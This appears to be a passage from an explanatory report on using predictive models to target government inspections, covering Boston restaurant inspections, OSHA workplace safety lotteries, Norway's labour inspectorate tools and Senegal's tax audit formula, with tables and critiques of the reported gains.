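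The city piloted the runner-up model because its own staff could run it more easily. The model is a random forest of 1,001 trees, the same method used in the hazardous waste model.

### Three rankings in one list

Boston had 20 to 30 inspectors, each assigned to a neighbourhood for two years. They were supposed to visit every restaurant at least twice a year but reached only 40% of them. The pilot covered four periods of two weeks between 1 February and 25 March 2016, and left out complaint visits, re-inspections and high-risk places such as hospitals. In each period, three methods ranked the restaurants in a neighbourhood:

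- **Inspectors' judgement:** the inspector ranked restaurants in the order they intended to visit them.
- **Simple average:** the city ranked restaurants by the average number of violations at their past inspections.
- **Random forest:** the contest model ranked restaurants using past inspections and Yelp data, such as review text, star ratings and price range.

The city's data team took each method's highest-ranked restaurants (usually 15 to 21), removed duplicates and shuffled the rest into a single list. Inspectors were asked to work down the list. They knew that the data team had added restaurants likely to have violations, but nobody told them that an algorithm had picked these.

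Shuffling the list gave each method's choices the same chance of appearing near the top. Inspectors also could not infer a restaurant's risk from its position, as they could with a ranked list.

The lists were far too long. Inspectors visited 361 of the 1,042 restaurants on them. For the last two periods, the city refilled the lists with restaurants left over from earlier periods, which may have upset the balance between methods. The results were similar when the researchers used only the first two periods.

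### What inspectors found

The main analysis covers the 674 restaurants that at least one method ranked in its top 20. Inspectors visited 280 of them. The averages in the last column are calculated from the estimates in the 2022 draft.

| Ranked in the top 20 by | Restaurants | Visited | Share visited | Average violation points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspectors only | 293 | 171 | 58% | 6.8 |
| Simple average only | 97 | 28 | 29% | 11.7 |
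| Random forest only | 108 | 29 | 27% | 11.8 |
| Two or three methods | 176 | 52 | 30% | 14.5 |

Restaurants that only the algorithms chose had about five more points than those that only the inspectors chose, or one additional severe violation per restaurant. That is a gain of 72% for the simple average and 74% for the random forest. The gains fall to 58% and 60% if the inspectors' choices also include restaurants that one of the algorithms picked. The 2019 draft counted a restaurant once for every method that ranked it, and found gains of 49% and 55%. "Over 50%" is a fair summary of all these figures.

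The gain is measured in average points, which a few filthy kitchens could raise a good deal. We can therefore infer little from it about precision, the share of inspected restaurants in violation. The pilot also included no randomly chosen restaurants, so we can't tell from it whether the inspectors' own choices were better than chance.

### Good lists and good visits

The precision of a list counts every restaurant on it, while the precision of the visits counts only the restaurants that inspectors choose to go to. If a share $s$ of visits goes to the model's choices, then

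$$\text{precision of visits} = s \times p_{\text{model}} + (1-s) \times p_{\text{own}}$$

$p_{\text{model}}$ and $p_{\text{own}}$ are the hit rates for the model's choices and the inspector's own choices. The visits achieve exactly the share $s$ of the possible gain.

Suppose an inspector can make 60 visits and receives a shuffled list of 120 restaurants. The inspector chose half of them, with a 30% hit rate, and the model chose the other half, with a 60% hit rate.

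| How the inspector chooses | Visits to model's choices | Visits to own choices | Hits | Precision of visits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own choices only | 0 | 60 | 18 | 30% |
| Mixed list, half as likely to visit the model's choices | 20 | 40 | 24 | 40% |
| Mixed list, in order | 30 | 30 | 27 | 45% |
| Model's choices only | 60 | 0 | 36 | 60% |

The reluctant inspector gets only six of the 18 hits the model could have added. Nine are lost because half of the list came from the inspector, and the other three because of overrides.

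Boston's figures have a similar pattern. Of the 280 visits, 202 went to restaurants in the inspectors' own top 20s, including some that an algorithm had also picked, and these averaged 7.9 points. The other 78 went to restaurants that only the algorithms had picked, and these averaged 12.6. Visited restaurants in at least one algorithm's top 20 averaged 13.0. The average for all 280 visits was 9.2, about a quarter of the way from 7.9 to 13.0.

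If inspectors had visited the same proportion of every group in the table of results, they would have averaged about 10.3 points per visit, assuming the restaurants they skipped were like the ones they visited. On that assumption, overrides lowered the average by about one point, which comes to roughly 300 points over all visits. Mixing in the inspectors' own choices lowered the total by more than that, but without those choices there would have been nothing to compare the algorithms with.

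Kim and colleagues write in one summary that the gains in prediction "did not result in improved decisions", and in the other that they "do not fully translate" into better decisions. The second description is closer to the figures in the draft, because the visits still found about 16% more points than the inspectors' own choices did.

### The restaurants nobody visited

Inspectors skipped about 70% of the restaurants that only an algorithm had picked. If they visited the dirtiest of these and skipped the clean ones, the algorithms would look better than they were. The pilot reduced this problem of selective labels by giving inspectors all three methods' picks, but could not remove it because inspectors still chose which restaurants to visit.

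The researchers looked for signs of such picking. If inspectors had visited only the algorithms' top choices, the visited restaurants would have ranked higher in the algorithms' rankings than in the inspectors' own. They ranked about one place lower, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The 2019 draft, with a slightly different sample, found a small difference in the other direction. Violations didn't vary noticeably with rank within the top 20, so a difference of a place or two would hardly matter.

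These checks can detect selection only if it was based on information the algorithms had. They would not detect, for example, an inspector choosing a restaurant from the list, whatever its rank, because it had smelled of a blocked drain the week before.

A rough calculation suggests that this kind of selection would have to be strong to explain the whole difference. Inspectors visited 57 of the 205 restaurants that just one algorithm, and not the inspectors, had picked, and these averaged 11.8 points. For all 205 to average only 6.8, the same as the restaurants that only the inspectors picked, the 148 they skipped would have to average about 4.9. Inspectors would have to be very good at spotting the worst of the algorithms' choices but much less good at making their own. That is possible but not very likely, so the direction of the result seems more reliable than its size. Glaeser and colleagues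 accept that the skipped restaurants could have been much cleaner.

Part of the gain in Boston could also come from sending inspectors to restaurants that were new to them. The algorithms tended to pick younger restaurants, which inspectors were less likely to have visited before. Jin and Lee (2014), in *A Tale of Repetition*, found that Florida inspectors who were new to a restaurant reported 27% more violations in the raw data. That effect is much smaller than the gain in Boston, so it could explain only some of it.

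### A spreadsheet against a random forest

The random forest improved on the simple average by 0.15 points per restaurant, but it required a contest, a data-sharing arrangement with Yelp and staff who could run the code. A department can calculate the simple average in a spreadsheet using only its own records.

There were only 28 visits for one method and 29 for the other, too few to establish that the simple average and the random forest are equally good. The 95% interval for the difference runs from 3.8 points in favour of the simple average to 4.1 in favour of the random forest, and a difference of either size would be about a third of the average score. In the pilot, the simple average beat the inspectors' judgement by a wide margin, and any advantage of the random forest over the simple average was too small to detect.

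The difference may be small because both methods rely heavily on the same past inspections. Reviews may also add little to a full inspection record, as Altenburger and Ho found in Seattle. And they may already have prompted restaurants that are more visible on review sites to fix some of what inspectors would have found. *Consumer Reviews and Regulation* (2024), the working paper behind Farronato and Zervas's New York findings, reports that these restaurants commit fewer of the violations that reviews tend to reveal.

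Restaurants that both algorithms picked but inspectors did not averaged 14.9 points, about three more than those that only one algorithm picked. The difference could be due to chance, since there were only 21 such visits. If the difference is real, a department with two scores that are easy to produce could start with the restaurants that rank high on both.

A simple average can't score a restaurant without past inspections, and one terrible visit can put a new restaurant above an old one with a long record of bad visits. It also reflects how strict the earlier inspectors were, which was a very large problem in Chicago.

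### Why inspectors passed over the algorithms' choices

When city staff later asked inspectors why they had departed from the list, the most common reason was distance. They said restaurants had been added without regard to travel, so they had gone to the closest places they thought likely to have violations. The researchers compared the length of each trip with the distance to the nearest algorithm-chosen restaurant that the inspector had left unvisited, and the unvisited restaurant was often closer. The comparison covers one trip at a time, so an inspector following a sensible route through several restaurants could still have passed over a closer one.

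The researchers also checked whether inspectors were serving the department's other aims. The figures below are averages for restaurants that only one method ranked in its top 20.

| | Inspectors | Simple average | Random forest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Days since last inspection | 181 | 165 | 153 |
| Severe violations | 1.1 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Yelp reviews | 154 | 144 | 120 |
| Years in business | 7.3 | 3.2 | 1.7 |
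| Chain restaurants | 10% | 4% | 0% |
| Seafood restaurants | 6% | 5% | 0% |

The restaurants inspectors chose were somewhat more overdue for inspection than the algorithms' choices and had somewhat more reviews, a rough sign of how many people eat there, but neither difference was statistically significant. The algorithms' choices had slightly more violations at every level of severity, so inspectors did worse on severity, if anything. In the published version, Kim and colleagues conclude that inspectors overrode the algorithms partly to serve other aims, but did not improve the outcomes.

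Rules of thumb fit the evidence better. People involved in the pilot said inspectors associated violations with older restaurants, chains, seafood and cheaper places. Age is the clearest difference in the table, where the restaurants inspectors chose were more than twice as old as those either algorithm chose. But this evidence is about the restaurants inspectors put on their own lists. The evidence that they used these rules to decide which ones to visit is weaker. Visited restaurants had been open for 5.5 years on average and unvisited ones for 4.3, a gap well within the margin of error. Chains and seafood restaurants were about equally common in both groups. Glaeser and colleagues say they can't determine the cause.

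Two other explanations seem less likely. Psychologists have found that people often distrust algorithms after seeing them make mistakes, but Boston's inspectors did not know that algorithms were involved, and they reportedly welcomed the use of data. Inspectors might also have spared owners they knew, but they had little time to get to know owners because they changed neighbourhoods every two years and often visited a restaurant less than twice a year.

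The length of the lists probably made this worse. An inspector with time for only a third of a list has to skip the rest, whatever they think of the method, and would naturally start with the restaurants they had already planned to visit. Assigned tax audits in Senegal also went undone. Cutting each list to the inspector's capacity would have made it clearer whether inspectors were rejecting the added restaurants or running out of time.

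It can also be right to override a list. In the 2019 draft, the algorithms were more likely than inspectors to pick restaurants serving ethnic cuisine, and some departments are wary of targeting them. A department that shares this concern has to account for it in the model or let someone correct the list.

Evidence from American courts suggests that few people override algorithms well. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang studied judges who decide on bail with the help of a risk score. When judges overrode the algorithm's recommendation, 90% of them did worse than the algorithm would have, and most did no better than random choice. The other 10% did better than the algorithm. In Boston's pilot, nearly all the inspectors favoured their own choices, but with only about 20 visits per inspector, the pilot was too small to identify any who overrode the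 list well.

A department could learn which overrides are useful by asking inspectors to record why they skip a restaurant and by later inspecting some of the skipped restaurants. Data-Smart City Solutions' *Analytics with a Side of Discretion* proposed recording these reasons, which it called "documented exceptions", at the time of the contest. Boston asked inspectors for their reasons only after the pilot ended. The EPA's planned trial would also survey inspectors beforehand.

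### What other departments do

Kim and colleagues interviewed 55 inspection departments. Some had run pilots that used data to prioritise inspections, and all of them left inspectors considerable authority over where to go.

The 2022 draft reports answers from the 29 departments interviewed by then, which covered 37 of the largest American cities. Seven used a data-driven method to guide inspections. Two of these had tried complex models with outside data but dropped them for something simpler. The other 22 used no data-driven method, and most of them said they lacked the data or the technical skill. Yet every department had its past inspection results, the only data that the simple average in Boston required. About three-quarters of the 29 were behind on their inspections.

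Managers gave practical reasons for leaving the choice to inspectors. One pointed out that restaurants near a baseball stadium need more attention as the season approaches, which a model might not account for. Others wanted inspectors to group visits by area instead of driving across the county. Two departments said that the freedom to choose helps prevent burnout, a benefit that violation counts would not measure.

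Where departments offered recommendations, many inspectors ignored them. At one department with 36 inspectors, 39% never used the recommendations and only four people used them every week. At another, about a third of inspectors used the software regularly. The departments reported these figures themselves, and low use doesn't necessarily mean that inspectors chose badly. But with so little use, a model's theoretical hit rate would be a poor guide to what those departments find.

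Boston kept experimenting with targeting for a few years after the pilot, then ended the programme. By 2022 the department had gone back to its old system, where the only data it used to set priorities were the number of inspections each place required and complaints about specific incidents.

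## Workplace safety inspections in the United States and Norway

Researchers studying OSHA's workplace inspections estimated how many injuries each visit prevented, whereas in the Boston pilot, visits were judged by the violations inspectors found. The researchers simulated other ways of choosing workplaces and found that OSHA could have prevented about twice as many serious injuries with the same number of inspections. Norway's labour inspectorate has built a machine-learning tool for choosing workplaces and has field-tested a model that chooses what inspectors check once they arrive.

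### How OSHA's lottery served as an experiment

An earlier form of OSHA's Site-Specific Targeting programme ran from 1999 to 2014. Each year OSHA drew up two lists from a survey of 60,000 to 80,000 workplaces in hazardous industries. The roughly 3,500 workplaces with the highest injury rates went on the primary list, and roughly the next 7,000 went on the secondary. Few local offices could inspect every workplace on their lists, so each office entered the number of inspections it expected to make, and OSHA's software picked that many workplaces at random.

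The software drew workplaces at random from each office's list, so any later difference in injuries between those drawn and the rest should be an effect of the draw. Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2023), in *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting*, estimate that each inspection led to 2.4 fewer serious injuries (those that keep a worker away from work) over five years, a 9% reduction. The sample contains 16,141 cases from the 2001 to 2010 lists, and the software had drawn 6,977 of them.

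The draw did not fully determine who got a visit. By the end of the fourth year after the listing year, inspectors had visited 78% of the drawn workplaces, but also 28% of the others, mostly because these came up in later years. A plain comparison of the two groups therefore understates the effect of a visit. Johnson and colleagues found that being drawn lowered serious injuries by 3.5%. At the start of each of the five years, the share of workplaces that had already had a visit was on average 40 percentage points higher in the drawn group. A rough version of the adjustment divides one figure by the other:

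$$\text{effect of a visit} \approx \frac{\text{effect of being drawn}}{\text{difference in share visited}} = \frac{3.5\%}{0.40} \approx 9\%$$

The 95% interval for the effect of being drawn is wide, running from 0.2% to 6.8%, which would put the effect of a visit anywhere from under 1% to about 17%. An earlier analysis of the same lottery, which followed a plan the researchers had published in advance, found a smaller effect. Arnold Ventures, which funded the study, puts that effect at 4%, or 0.8 injuries per inspection, in its summary *A Randomized Controlled Trial of Workplace Health and Safety Inspections*, and calls the evidence highly suggestive but not yet strong (p = 0.07). The earlier analysis covered four years instead of five and did not correct for later visits to workplaces in the comparison group.

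The main reason to believe a figure near 9% is that an earlier study found a similar one. *Making Workplaces Safer Through Machine Learning* (The Regulatory Review, 2024) cites that study, in which the same three researchers looked at randomly chosen inspections in California and found that injury rates fell by 9.4%.

### Ranking by risk and ranking by benefit

An agency that wants to prevent injuries can rank workplaces in three ways:

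- **Past injuries:** the number already on record.
- **Predicted injuries:** the number a model expects in the coming years if nobody inspects.
- **Predicted injuries prevented:** the difference between the number expected without a visit and the number expected with one.

In symbols, let $Y(0)$ be the injuries a workplace would have without a visit and $Y(1)$ the injuries it would have with one. For a workplace with characteristics $x$, ranking by risk uses the expected value of $Y(0)$, while ranking by benefit uses

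$$B(x) = E[\,Y(0) - Y(1) \mid x\,]$$

The two can disagree. Suppose an inspector has time for one visit and has to choose between a foundry and a warehouse.

| Serious injuries over five years | Foundry | Warehouse |
|---|---|---|
| On record for the past five years | 28 | 16 |
| Predicted without a visit | 30 | 18 |
| Predicted with a visit | 29 | 14 |
| Predicted to be prevented | 1 | 4 |

The foundry ranks first in both past and predicted injuries, but inspecting the warehouse would prevent four times as many injuries as inspecting the foundry. This may be because most of the foundry's injuries are strains from heavy lifting that no safety rule covers, while the warehouse's come from unguarded loading docks, which an inspector can order the owner to fix.

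The benefit of a visit is the predicted number of injuries multiplied by the share that the visit would prevent. In the example, that share is about 3% at the foundry and 22% at the warehouse. If it were 9% at both, a visit would prevent 2.7 injuries at the foundry and 1.6 at the warehouse, and ranking by risk would correctly put the foundry first. The clean water programme involves a similar choice between the probability of a breach and its size. However, an agency can eventually observe the size of a breach, but it can never observe how many injuries a particular visit prevented.

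Ranking by risk depends on the assumption that people or places at higher risk also gain more from help. *Comparing Targeting Strategies for Maximizing Social Welfare with Limited Resources* (2024) describes a way to test this assumption by estimating how a programme's effect changes with the risk score. The assumption sometimes fails. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) cites a study in which a model was more accurate than earlier ones at predicting how long people would keep claiming unemployment benefits, but its predictions were generally unrelated to how much people gained from the services offered.

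### Estimating the injuries a visit would prevent

No workplace can show what would have happened both with and without a visit. Similar workplaces on either side of a lottery can stand in for each other, however, and Johnson and colleagues used this to estimate the benefit:

1. They split the workplaces in the lottery at random into two halves.
2. On the first half, they trained a causal forest, a relative of the random forest used for hazardous waste. Its trees look for questions that separate workplaces where the draw made a large difference from those where it made little. Within each resulting group, the estimated benefit is the average number of injuries at undrawn workplaces minus the average at drawn ones.
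3. They trained a second model on the undrawn workplaces in the first half to predict injuries without a visit. This model, a Super Learner, combines several prediction methods.
4. They applied both models to the second half and marked the workplaces that each ranking would have chosen.
5. Among the marked workplaces, they compared the injuries that actually occurred at those the software had drawn and at those it had not.
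6. They multiplied the difference by the number of workplaces OSHA would have assigned for inspection, repeated the procedure on 250 random splits and took the median.

Suppose a ranking marks 400 workplaces in the second half. The 170 that the software had drawn went on to average 6.2 serious injuries a year, and the other 230 averaged 7.0. The ranking is credited with preventing 0.8 serious injuries a year at each workplace drawn. A bad causal forest would produce a bad ranking but could not make it look good, because the comparison uses real outcomes at workplaces that were not used to build the forest.

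The predictors included each workplace's injury history, industry, size and location, and a credit score for how promptly the firm paid its bills. The injury predictions were good, accounting for 68% of the variation in later injuries among workplaces not drawn in OSHA's lottery in the second half, and they were close to the actual numbers on average. Nobody can check the predicted benefits in the same way. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* warns that benefit is much harder to estimate than risk and impossible to evaluate in prior data. The lottery allowed a check of the average benefit for a group of workplaces, but not of the benefit at any one of them.

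### Injuries prevented with the same number of visits

*Improving Regulatory Targeting* (2024), a post on the economics blog *Conversable Economist*, quotes each ranking's results relative to what the programme actually achieved.

| How OSHA chooses workplaces | Serious injuries prevented |
|---|---|
| Actual programme | 1.0 |
| Highest past injuries (four-year average) | 1.9 times as many |
| Highest predicted injuries | 2.1 times as many |
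| Highest predicted injuries prevented | 2.2 times as many |

Ranking workplaces by their four-year average of injuries achieves three-quarters of the best ranking's gain and needs no machine learning. In Boston, too, a method simple enough for a spreadsheet captured most of what a complex model could offer. The actual OSHA programme used injury rates from a single year, two years earlier, and then chose at random among all workplaces above the cutoff. But injuries at one workplace vary a lot from year to year. Conversable Economist gives the example of a firm that has one bad episode every 20 years and quickly fixes the cause, which could land on OSHA's list after its bad year even though an inspection would do little there. A four-year average picks out firms with lasting problems.

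The researchers estimate that up to 16,000 more injuries would have been prevented over the decade, worth about $850 million. If the 16,000 refers to the best ranking, the actual programme prevented about 13,000, and the best ranking would have prevented about 4,000 more than ranking by the four-year average. If that difference is real, it would be well worth the cost of a model.

Ranking workplaces by predicted benefit may not prevent more injuries than ranking them by predicted risk. In a check on OSHA's lists from 2007 to 2010, being drawn for inspection prevented 0.79 serious injuries a year at workplaces with the highest predicted injuries and 0.59 at those with the highest predicted benefit. With models trained on a different set of years, the figures were 0.97 and 0.66. One set of models used only data from before 2007, which OSHA would have had at the time, but the paper's labels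 conflict about which set that is. The estimates were higher for ranking by risk both times, but the standard errors are about 0.3, too large to tell which ranking is better.

Ranking by predicted injuries probably did so well because the number of injuries differs far more between workplaces than the percentage that a visit prevents. If one plant has ten times as many injuries as another, a visit there prevents more injuries unless its percentage effect is less than a tenth as large. An agency that has no records from an inspection lottery can still train a model to predict injuries from ordinary data, and in OSHA's case that would have been about as good as predicting how many injuries an inspection would prevent.

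### How far to trust the doubling

OSHA never used any of these rankings to choose inspections. The doubling comes from a simulation, but the simulation used real outcomes from a lottery, which makes it stronger evidence than most backtests.

The simulation only reranked workplaces already on OSHA's lists, so it left out dangerous sites that the survey missed or that had reported a low injury rate two years earlier. *OSHA's Site-Specific Targeting Program Has Limitations on Targeting and Inspecting High-Risk Worksites* (2012), an audit by the Department of Labor's inspector general, found that the programme's inspections missed some of the industries and worksites with the most serious injuries. Ranking those sites too might prevent more injuries than the simulation suggests, but the lottery provides no evidence about them.

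The comparison with the actual programme is also somewhat unequal. OSHA's lists used injuries per 100 workers, while the models predicted the total number of injuries, which favours large workplaces. A factory with 1,000 workers and a rate of 8 has 80 injuries a year, while a more dangerous workshop with 50 workers and a rate of 14 has seven. The factory is the better choice if the aim is to prevent as many injuries as possible, but it probably takes longer to inspect. The simulation fixed the number of inspections, not the hours, so some of the gain might disappear if OSHA had to pay for longer visits out of the same budget.

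A new ranking could also change how employers behave before anyone inspects them. Johnson and colleagues tested for this by comparing workplaces just above and just below a list's cutoff. Those just above it were about 30 percentage points more likely to be inspected, but among uninspected workplaces, injuries were about the same on both sides of the cutoff. This is reassuring for the simulation, which ignores such reactions. But OSHA didn't tell employers they were on a list until an inspector arrived, and the cutoffs usually changed from year to year, so employers had little chance to respond in advance. They might respond to a ranking that OSHA published and kept stable.

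Employers also report their own injury figures. The true effect of a visit would be larger than 9% if inspections led some employers to keep fuller records, and smaller if inspections led them to hide injuries. Excluding every workplace that OSHA had ever cited for poor record-keeping changed the estimated effect of being drawn for inspection only from 3.5% to 4.0%. Using the figures for targeting year after year is a greater danger, because a firm that reports fewer injuries would move down the list.

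### OSHA's targeting now

OSHA has not built machine-learned risk rankings into its main programme for planned inspections. Its May 2025 directive still uses hand-written rules. OSHA mainly selects employers that had a high injury rate in 2023, and under another rule it selects those whose rate rose between 2021 and 2023, according to J. J. Keller's *OSHA updates Site-Specific Targeting program* (2025). It can also select employers that failed to submit their figures.

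The rule for rising rates uses three years of data, so it relies less on a single bad year, but it selects for an upward trend and would miss a workplace whose rate has been consistently high. Like the programme in the study, the main rule still uses a single year's rate, which was about two years old when the directive took effect. OSHA could replace that rate with an average over several years, which requires no machine learning and is the change best supported by evidence.

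OSHA's software still draws workplaces from the lists at random, so researchers could repeat the study on current inspections. An agency that visited the highest-ranked workplaces instead would lose this source of evidence unless it set aside some visits for workplaces chosen at random.

### Norway's risk tool and the public dataset

The Norwegian Labour Inspection Authority supervises more than 220,000 businesses and has developed a tool to find high-risk companies. Dahl and Starren (2019) discuss the tool in *The Future role of Big Data and machine learning*, an article for the EU's workplace safety agency, EU-OSHA. EU-OSHA writes that the tool "appears to target high-risk companies with a significant degree of precision". The article itself concludes that a combination of artificial and human intelligence is likely to work best.

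Later results were less encouraging. In *A Dataset for Efforts Towards Achieving the Sustainable Development Goal* (2022), Flogard, who worked for the authority, and Mengshoel released records of 63,634 Norwegian inspections from January 2012 to June 2019 and tested seven standard methods on them. Inspectors had found at least one violation on 74% of the visits. The best models had an AUC of 0.68. When they flagged roughly half of the inspections, 84% of those had found a violation, and recall was about 52%.

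Flagging every inspection would have given a precision of 74%, so precision rose by only about 14%. Flogard and Mengshoel instead describe the gain as a 66% rise in the odds of a violation, from 3.16 to 5.25. Odds exaggerate the improvement when violations are this common, as they did for the restaurants flagged from web searches. The figure of 3.16 is also wrong, since a rate of 74% means odds of about 2.8. In a doctoral thesis at the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, *Improving Labour Inspection Efficiency via Machine Learning* (2024), Flogard concluded that accurate prediction was difficult even with the best methods.

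Yet Flogard and Mengshoel also cite Dahl and Starren's article as evidence that violations are "far more common" in organisations that a model has selected. The two claims can both be true, because a tool could clearly separate the businesses at the top and bottom of its ranking and still be mediocre at ordering the many in between. If the scores of violators and compliant businesses follow two bell curves of equal width, an AUC of 0.68 gives a precision of about 84% among the top 46%, which matches the published result. On the same assumption, about 93% of the top 4% would be in violation, compared with 42% of the bottom 4%.

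The authority can inspect only a small share of businesses, so the model's accuracy at the top of the risk ranking matters most. The dataset averages about 8,600 inspections a year, so if it contains most of the authority's visits, inspectors reach about 4% of businesses annually. Flogard and Mengshoel set their cutoff at the median score, so their results provide little evidence of how well the model would perform if inspectors visited only the top 4%.

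There are other reasons why a model might do worse on the public data than the authority's own tool:

- **Predictors:** the dataset covers industry, county, number of employees and hundreds of financial figures, but not a business's earlier inspection results. To protect businesses, the researchers also left out names, exact locations and the rules each one had broken. A firm's past record was a useful predictor in Lombardy.
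- **Label:** a visit counts as a hit if it finds any violation at all. With a base rate of 74% among the inspected businesses, even perfect prediction could raise the hit rate by only 35%. A model that predicts serious violations has more room to improve.
- **Selection:** most of the inspections followed a risk assessment, so the dataset contains few businesses that looked safe. Telling violators apart is harder among businesses that somebody already suspected.

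The last point also affects the favourable claim. Inspectors can find far more violations at the businesses a tool selects partly because of what they expect to find there, or because they use different checklists. A field test that included some randomly chosen businesses would separate these effects from the tool's accuracy.

Flogard and Mengshoel also question whether injury reports, which the American study uses, are reliable enough for choosing inspections, because firms underreport accidents. The Norwegian inspection results avoid that problem but have selective labels, another serious weakness, which the American data largely lack.

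### Choosing what to check

Norwegian inspectors work from checklists, and the authority had 369 of them. A typical visit covers only a few of the hundreds of rules that might apply, so an inspector at the right workplace may still check the wrong rules. Choosing checklist items is the same kind of problem as choosing sites, with the items as the targets and the length of the checklist as the capacity.

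*Creating Explainable Dynamic Checklists via Machine Learning to Ensure Decent Working Environment* (2023), by Flogard, Mengshoel and colleagues, tests a model that creates a new checklist for every visit. An inspector enters the workplace's industry and municipality. The model then searches about 60,000 past inspections for similar workplaces, estimates how likely each of 1,967 possible items is to reveal a violation, and selects a short list. As the inspector fills in the checklist, the model updates its estimates and may suggest more items. It shows which earlier answer most influenced each suggestion.

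Seven inspectors volunteered for the field test. Between March and October 2022 they made 69 visits with the new checklists and 171 with the usual paper ones.

| Industry | Visits with new checklist | Violations per visit, new | Violations per visit, paper | Items in violation, new | Items in violation, paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hotels and restaurants | 33 | 9.0 | 7.5 | 53% | 42% |
| Construction | 17 | 2.9 | 2.9 | 17% | 14% |
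| Other | 19 | 3.5 | 2.8 | 22% | 15% |
| All | 69 | 6.0 | 3.7 | 35% | 15% |

Flogard and colleagues acknowledge that the overall 63% rise in violations per visit is misleading. Inspectors used the new checklists mostly in hotels and restaurants, where violations are common, and the paper checklists mostly in construction. If the visits with paper checklists had covered the same mix of industries as those with the new ones, they would have averaged about 5.1 violations. The gain would then be about 19%, or one more violation per visit.

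Flogard and colleagues describe the increases outside construction as significant, but if the margins they print are standard errors, the differences in violations per visit could be due to chance. The evidence for a rise in precision per item is stronger in hotels and restaurants and in the "other" group. Part of that rise comes from shorter checklists, which averaged 17 items instead of 21.

The inspectors also chose which workplaces to visit and knew which kind of checklist they were using. An inspector curious about the new software might have taken it to workplaces with obvious problems, or searched harder while using it. The researchers let inspectors choose workplaces so as not to disrupt the authority's work. Randomly assigning checklists to visits would have ruled out the first possibility while still allowing that choice.

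### The gap between the backtests and the field

Flogard and colleagues had already backtested the method in two ways. One backtest used only items with recorded results, and the other also used estimated results for items that nobody had checked. To compare the field results fairly with the backtests, they weighted the field results to match the mix of industries in the past data.

| Share of items in violation | New checklists | Paper checklists | Relative gain |
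|---|---|---|---|
| Backtest with estimated results | 50% | 18% | 178% |
| Backtest with recorded results only | 32% | 18% | 78% |
| Field test | 24% | 17% | 41% |

The paper checklists did almost exactly as well in the field as in the backtests, so a general change in inspectors' strictness or in the workplaces they visited can't easily explain the new checklists' drop in performance. Flogard and colleagues suggest that the way inspectors use the checklists may be responsible.

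Selective labels are another likely cause. Past records show the result for an item only where a checklist's author had thought it worth asking about, but the model can add that item to the list for a workplace where it makes no sense. In construction, inspectors marked 31% of the new checklists' items as "not relevant" or "not controlled", which counted as finding no violation. The rat model in Washington failed in a similar way after learning only from blocks where somebody had complained. At the EPA, however, the gain was larger in the field than in the backtest, so an agency can't simply reduce every backtest estimate by a fixed percentage.

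There was still a gain in the field, and inspectors reported finding violations they would not normally have thought to look for. Items the model added during a visit revealed violations 49% of the time, compared with about 33% for items on the original list. But the new checklists were harder to memorise and required more attention, and the extra violations created more paperwork.

### What Norway uses now

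In 2023 Flogard and colleagues reported that the authority planned to develop the prototype into a national system that would replace all 369 checklists. It is unclear whether this has happened. EU-OSHA's case study summary *Norwegian Labour Inspectorate's risk-based-strategy* (May 2024) describes inspectors choosing targets using tip-offs, official reports and their own expertise. It does not mention a learned model, though its "range of information sources" could well include one.

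## Tax audits in Senegal and hospital inspections in England

Senegal's tax authority and England's hospital regulator both used risk scores that people had built by hand, not scores learned from past inspections, so their results are not direct evidence about machine learning. They do provide a baseline for judging risk scores and show several ways in which targeting can fail. In a field test in Senegal, audits chosen by a formula detected 47% less tax evasion than audits chosen by inspectors. In England, the score misjudged more than half of the hospital organisations in a test against later inspections.

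### How Senegal split its audit programme

Until 2017, Senegalese tax inspectors chose every firm they audited. From 2018, economists working with the tax authority let a formula choose about half of the planned audits in the participating offices. *How to Target Enforcement at Scale* (Bachas, Brockmeyer and colleagues, 2022) covers both full audits, which a team carries out at the firm's premises and which can take up to a year, and desk audits, which a single inspector carries out from the office using tax returns and other records. The researchers also picked about a tenth of the desk audits at random, all in the first two years.

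The formula used ten indicators in its last version. Four were discrepancies between a firm's tax return and other records, such as declared sales too low for the goods it had imported or the payments it had received from the state. The other six were anomalies, such as a profit margin far below that of similar firms. The researchers gave each indicator a value based on its size, multiplied it by a weight and added up the last four years:

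$$\text{score} = \sum_{t} v_t \sum_{j} w_j\, d_{jt}$$

Here $d_{jt}$ is the value of indicator $j$ in year $t$, $w_j$ is the weight of that indicator, and $v_t$ is slightly larger for recent years. The researchers chose the weights using their own judgement. They gave discrepancies more weight than anomalies, because an anomaly such as a low profit may only mean that business is bad.

The researchers had considered machine learning. An early random forest predicted past evasion about as well as the hand-made indicators, but it was harder to explain to inspectors, and the authority had few digitised audit results to train it on.

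The two methods chose very different firms. Slides from the research programme EDI (2018) show that only 33 of the 779 desk audits in the first round were on both lists. The formula's choices had an average risk score of 95, compared with 33 for the inspectors' choices and 25 for the random ones. Inspectors evidently looked for something the formula barely measured. They also chose larger firms, with reported sales 50% to 80% higher than those of the firms the formula chose.

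Inspectors knew which cases they or their managers had chosen. The other cases, chosen by the formula or at random, were all labelled "New methods". The tax authority's leadership asked inspectors to work through the cases in a mixed order but could not force them to. The experiment did not change anyone's pay or career incentives.

### Which results stand

The current abstract of *Algorithms and Bureaucrats* (Bachas, Brockmeyer and colleagues, 2025) reports that audits selected by the formula were 17 percentage points less likely to be conducted than those selected by tax officials, and detected 47% less evasion. They were also less cost-effective and did not reduce corruption. At the EPA, by contrast, the model's list did better than the agency's.

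Earlier versions gave other figures.

| Version | Gap in audits carried out | Evasion detected by the formula's audits |
|---|---|---|
| Draft, 2021 | Formula's audits started and finished less often | Equivalent rate |
| Draft, January 2022 | 4 points (12 for full audits) | Equivalent rate |
| Seminar abstract, April 2024 | Formula's audits less likely | Similar amount |
| First abstracts of the final paper, 2025 | 18 points | 89% less |
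| Current abstract and replication files | 17 points | 47% less |

The last row is the one to cite. *Reproducibility package for Algorithms And Bureaucrats* (Brockmeyer, Bachas and colleagues, 2026) gives the same figures as the current abstract. In January 2026, World Bank reviewers Reyes Retana and Smith reran the code on the confidential data and reproduced every table and figure in the main text (*Algorithms and Bureaucrats*, 2026). Their check rules out many clerical errors, but it can't show that the tax records were complete or that the comparison was fair.

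The 89% appears in the Centre for Economic Policy Research's edition of the paper and in an earlier abstract of the World Bank's. Neither edition's abstract explains the change, but the arithmetic suggests a simple reason. If the inspectors' audits detected 89% more than the formula's, then the formula's detected

$$1 - \frac{1}{1.89} \approx 47\%$$

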